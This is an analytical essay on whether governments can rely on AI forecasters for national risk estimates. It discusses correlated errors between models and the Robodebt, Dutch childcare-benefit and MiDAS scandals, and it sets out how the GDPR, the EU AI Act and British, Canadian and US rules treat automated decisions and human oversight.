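AI forecasts are attractive because they are faster and cheaper than human ones. The Hindustan Times says that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from FutureSearch, another start-up, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At those prices, new estimates for all 95 national risks would cost about $950,000 from superforecasters and a few hundred dollars from an AI system. Officials could use AI to update the estimates every month instead of waiting for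 the next edition, and investigate any that changed sharply.

Departments could also use AI forecasters to ask many more questions about each risk. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is of limited use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why the event might happen and what would make it less likely. Human teams are usually too slow and expensive to work through dozens of variations, but a department could ask an AI forecaster how the chance of a blackout changes if a power station closes or a cable fails, and have engineers check the reasoning. This would be useful even if the systems' final percentages were unreliable, as long as officials remembered that the systems are known to be weak at conditional forecasts.

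### When every department asks the same models

British departments now estimate their own risks, with different staff and experts. Suppose three departments each have a 10% chance of missing the signs of a coming crisis. The chance that all three miss them is 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if all three rely on one model that has the same 10% chance of missing them.

Buying from three companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different developers, on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people in earlier research. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the squared error:

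(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Averaging the forecasts of three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the squared error, compared with about 53% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging even 100 such models would remove only 23%.

The comparison probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of 90 points, even though 10% was a reasonable forecast. The human figures also come from different questions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model.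 In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. Adding more bots can therefore make a combined forecast worse. Many of the 274 were weak, so the gap isn't evidence that the bots share errors.

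Officials share errors too, since they read the same newspapers and often went to the same universities. A government can get more independent estimates by combining different kinds of method. To estimate the risk of a pandemic, it could compare an AI forecast with a rate calculated from past events and with the estimates of experts it has tested on other questions. If the AI forecast is 1% and the historical rate is 9%, officials should find out why before averaging them. The experts would have to write down their estimates before seeing the AI forecast and without asking a chatbot.

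## What the law allows and who answers for errors

A government may have no right to act on an estimate, even a very accurate one. In the European Union and Britain, an agency can act on an automated estimate if the law permits that kind of decision and the person affected can ask someone to reconsider it. Canada's federal government allows this only for decisions with limited effects. Governments have had to answer for the harm when their automated systems went badly wrong, but usually years after the harm began. The rules mainly protect people from decisions about them as individuals, so they barely affect forecasts of floods, pandemics or attacks.

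### Robodebt

Australians on many benefits report their earnings every two weeks, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has figures for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began dividing these yearly figures by 26 and comparing the result with what people had reported. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the department treated the average as their real income and demanded money back, sometimes for payments from as early as 2010.

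Suppose Ines, a student, earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims a benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$500 reduces it by A$200. Averaging would therefore give Ines a debt of 13 × A$200 = A$2,600, although she reported her income correctly and was paid the right amount. An expert who analysed the scheme for a later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings, which few students have, and that the tax year doesn't match the academic year.

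Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed rule that was not learned from past cases and did not estimate the probability that somebody owed money. Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch often checked payslips or asked the employer. Under the scheme, claimants had to do that work, and they might need payslips from a job five years earlier. People still designed the scheme, answered complaints, heard appeals and collected the money.

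Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against the Robodebt scheme's use of income averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and each one helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

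The New Daily (2023) reports that the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) gives a broader count of more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. In 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

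The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and didn't comply with the law on calculating income. Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes in a preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she had expected to investigate how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. For example, the inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. The commission made 57 recommendations and asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit the systems.

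A sealed chapter of the Royal Commission's report recommends referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. Australia's anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025, ten years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain mistakes. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high.

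The model automated only the choice of whom to check, and families also came under suspicion without it when fraud teams investigated all the parents who used a particular childcare agency. Officials decided whether to stop a family's payments and how much to reclaim. They interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until 2019.

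The government has now recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, more than the often-quoted early figure of about 30,000 wrongly accused. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed tax officials, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law and the courts that had upheld it. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority separately fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality in a discriminatory way.

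Even a model that only selects people for checks can do serious harm when the checks have harsh consequences. Suppose one in ten families in each of two groups makes a small mistake, and families lose a year's benefit if a check finds one. If officials check 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, then 2% of families in the first group lose the benefit, compared with 0.5% in the second, though both groups make mistakes equally often.

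### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations with a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants had reported with information from their employers. When the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, the system could classify the case as fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

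The state later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them by itself, and 85% were wrong. An employee had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In all, the state had wrongly found fraud about 44,000 times. The error rate was lower when an employee was involved, but employees may have handled different kinds of cases.

In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages because it had taken their property without a fair procedure. The state settled the case for $20 million.

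### What defenders of models can reply

None of these cases shows a well-tested forecast doing worse than officials. Robodebt made no forecast, and MiDAS treated a mismatch and an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty. In the Netherlands, officials interpreted the law in a way that would have ruined families however the authority had chosen them. Testing Robodebt's income averaging on a few hundred claimants with known payslips would have exposed the flaw before the first letter went out. Agencies can test their systems, as Amsterdam did before it dropped its welfare model.

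The reply defends models' accuracy convincingly, but an accurate model can still harm many people at this scale. Suppose an agency automatically sends a debt notice to everyone to whom a perfectly calibrated model gives a 95% chance of owing money. If the agency sends 400,000 notices, 20,000 will go to people who owe nothing. The agency would need enough staff to hear their appeals, and those people would need to know that they could appeal.

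The law may require an agency to establish a fact when a model can only estimate its probability. Australian law, for example, based payments on what people had actually earned each fortnight. A 95% chance that a person owes money may be a good reason to ask for their payslips, but it doesn't establish the debt. It may therefore be lawful for an agency to use the estimate to choose whom to investigate, but unlawful to use it to demand payment.

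### When a score counts as a decision

The main European limit on automated decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Unlike most AI laws, Article 22 covers simple rules as well as learned models. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most importantly for governments, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

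Countries can use that last exception narrowly. German administrative law lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. An agency could automate the calculation of a fee from a fixed table, but it could hardly automate a decision about which family is dangerous, because that requires judgement.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a government to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off every result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws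 strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, since SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as making a decision and the bank didn't know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that one agency calculates and another uses. The court didn't say how much influence is enough, but an agency could measure the score's influence by hiding it in some cases, as researchers did in the Wisconsin bail trial. If caseworkers refused 90% of high-scoring applicants when they saw the score and 50% of similar applicants when they didn't, it would be hard to argue that the score was only background information.

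In 2025 the court also ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation in order to contest the result, so a complicated formula isn't enough.

These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, published by the law firm White & Case.

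### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may generally automate important decisions about people if they tell those affected about the decision and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply when a decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. Clicking "approve" without considering the case shouldn't count as meaningful involvement, though the Act doesn't set a minimum time for the review or level of knowledge for the reviewer.

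Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, bases the need for a human decision-maker on how much harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers place the system at one of four levels. At levels 1 and 2, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide alone. At levels 3 and 4, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

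This is a sensible way to decide where officials are most needed, but it doesn't make them good at finding a model's mistakes. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, and it has an interest in a low score. If Robodebt had been Canadian, its designers might have called a debt notice reversible because people could appeal.

The United States has no general law on automated government decisions. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 sets minimum requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The guidance doesn't cover states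 and counties, which run most criminal courts and child protection agencies.

American courts have set some limits on the use of risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS score in sentencing, although the formula was secret. But the score couldn't determine the sentence, and judges had to receive a written warning about its limitations. A judge can satisfy the limit on the score's role by giving other reasons for the sentence, and an appeal court can't easily tell whether she relied on those reasons or on the score.

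### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones. Providers, who build high-risk systems, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make oversight possible. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties.

The table shows how the Act treats various kinds of government risk estimate. Several rows come from two European Commission pages of examples, *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement*. The classification guidelines were still a draft in mid-2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, so some details may change.

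| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Estimating reoffending from a criminal record and other facts | High-risk |
| Estimating whether someone will be a victim of domestic violence | High-risk |
| Deciding benefit claims, or flagging them for a fraud check | High-risk |
| Predicting a wildfire and sending crews, or recommending where to send them | High-risk |
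| Analysing flood or wildfire data so that a commander can decide where to station crews in advance | On the high-risk list, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Forecasting floods, wildfires or weather in general | Not high-risk as an emergency-dispatch system |
| Assessing a terrorist threat purely for national security | Outside the Act |
| Averaging incomes by a fixed rule, as in Robodebt | Probably outside the Act, because the rule isn't AI |

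The Act bans only some uses of AI to predict crime. Police may not rate a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts. They may use AI to support a human assessment of whether he was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Act also lists some predictions of reoffending as high-risk, which means they are legal if the system meets the Act's requirements.

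Having a caseworker make the final decision does not exempt a benefit agency from the high-risk rules. The European Commission classes a system that flags applications for fraud checks as high-risk because a flag can delay or stop a payment, even when a person investigates it. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory work can be exempt, but AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that a system on the high-risk list is never exempt if it profiles people.

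The last row of the table shows a weakness in regulating by type of technology. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people, relied on a single arithmetic division, so Article 22 would have been more relevant to it than the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list also doesn't name child protection, so a tool that screens families for maltreatment would have to fall under another heading, such as access to public services, to count as high-risk.

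Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. White & Case give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list, such as benefits and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone still applies.

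### Does Article 14 require a person?

SAPEA's review of AI in crisis management claims that Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly prohibits high-risk systems that operate with no person in the loop. The review concludes that this rules out fully autonomous decisions for high-risk tasks, even when a disaster leaves little time to decide.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can "effectively be overseen by natural persons" during use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision requires an official to approve every output, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

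SAPEA is right that a high-risk system nobody could monitor or stop would be illegal. But an agency might comply with Article 14 if a system decided thousands of claims while staff watched for errors and stepped in when necessary. The European Commission's examples support this reading, since they include a system that "generates a decision" on a person's eligibility for social benefits, which the Commission calls high-risk, not prohibited. Such a system would still need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits full automation in these cases more directly than Article 14 does.

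Article 14 also requires providers to help the people who oversee a system remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty shouldn't fall mainly on providers. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls how many cases an official handles, how tired she is and whether she has been trained. They think agencies should share the duty, which is plausible, but the law doesn't expressly require this.

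They also worry that a provider will put a warning in the manual and consider the duty fulfilled. Proving otherwise would be hard, because careful officials also make mistakes, so a single wrong approval doesn't show automation bias. Experts would need to examine many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest looking at time stamps. If an official approved 600 fraud flags in a seven-hour day, for example, she spent an average of 42 seconds on each, and a court could reasonably doubt that she had considered them.

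A provider that wants to avoid blame might encourage officials to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names the risk of trusting AI too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. They suggest that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

If a high-risk system fails, regulators can fine the provider or the deployer for breaking the Act, but a fine doesn't compensate the person the system harmed. EU countries had until December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. Those rules apply to injuries and damaged property, so they wouldn't help a family whose only loss was a benefit. The family would have to challenge the agency's decision or sue for damages under national law.

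### Hazards and national security

A wrong flood forecast can lead to more deaths than a mistaken benefit decision, yet most of these rules don't apply to flood forecasts. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because a forecast isn't a decision about a particular person. The European Commission says the AI Act's rules for emergency dispatch don't cover general disaster forecasting, though a model that controls a dam could be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

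Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on how the forecast is used. If a program predicts where a wildfire will spread and a commander decides where to send crews, the program may be exempt. It is not exempt if it sends the crews itself or clearly recommends where they should go. This distinction is reasonable when the commander has time to question the forecast. If she has two minutes and no other information, she will probably have to follow it, and the distinction will matter little in practice.

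The AI Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. SAPEA warns that a country could exempt its AI tools from the Act by handling a terrorist attack or a chemical incident as a security matter. The Canadian and American rules have national-security exceptions too. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, police and other responders to assess the risk of emergencies in their areas, but doesn't specify whether a person or a model should make the estimates. A department could probably take its figures for the National Security Risk Assessment from an AI forecaster without breaking the rules on automated decisions.

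Courts have seldom held forecasters responsible for being wrong. After lobstermen drowned off Massachusetts in 1980 in a storm that the National Weather Service had not forecast, a judge awarded damages to their families because the agency had not repaired a wind sensor on a buoy. An appeals court overturned the award in 1986, holding that the law protected the government's choices about how to run its forecasting service. Replacing the forecasters with a model wouldn't obviously have changed that result, since officials would still have decided which buoys to repair.

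The best-known criminal case concerned what officials told the public. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy, a week after experts had met to discuss a series of small tremors. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter, mainly because residents had felt reassured and stayed indoors. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. It upheld the conviction of the official, who had publicly played down the danger, but shortened his sentence. A model could have given the same low probability of a major earthquake, but someone would still have had to decide what to tell residents.

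Governments more often answer for hazard estimates through public inquiries. In 2024 the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, partly because its risk assessment concentrated on influenza and relied too heavily on a single scenario. The inquiry could reach this conclusion because it had officials' papers and could question them under oath about their choices. If a department had bought its estimate from a company, investigators would also need to know which version of the model produced it, what officials had asked and which sources the model had used. Neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor Britain's rules on automated decisions would generally require the department to record this information.
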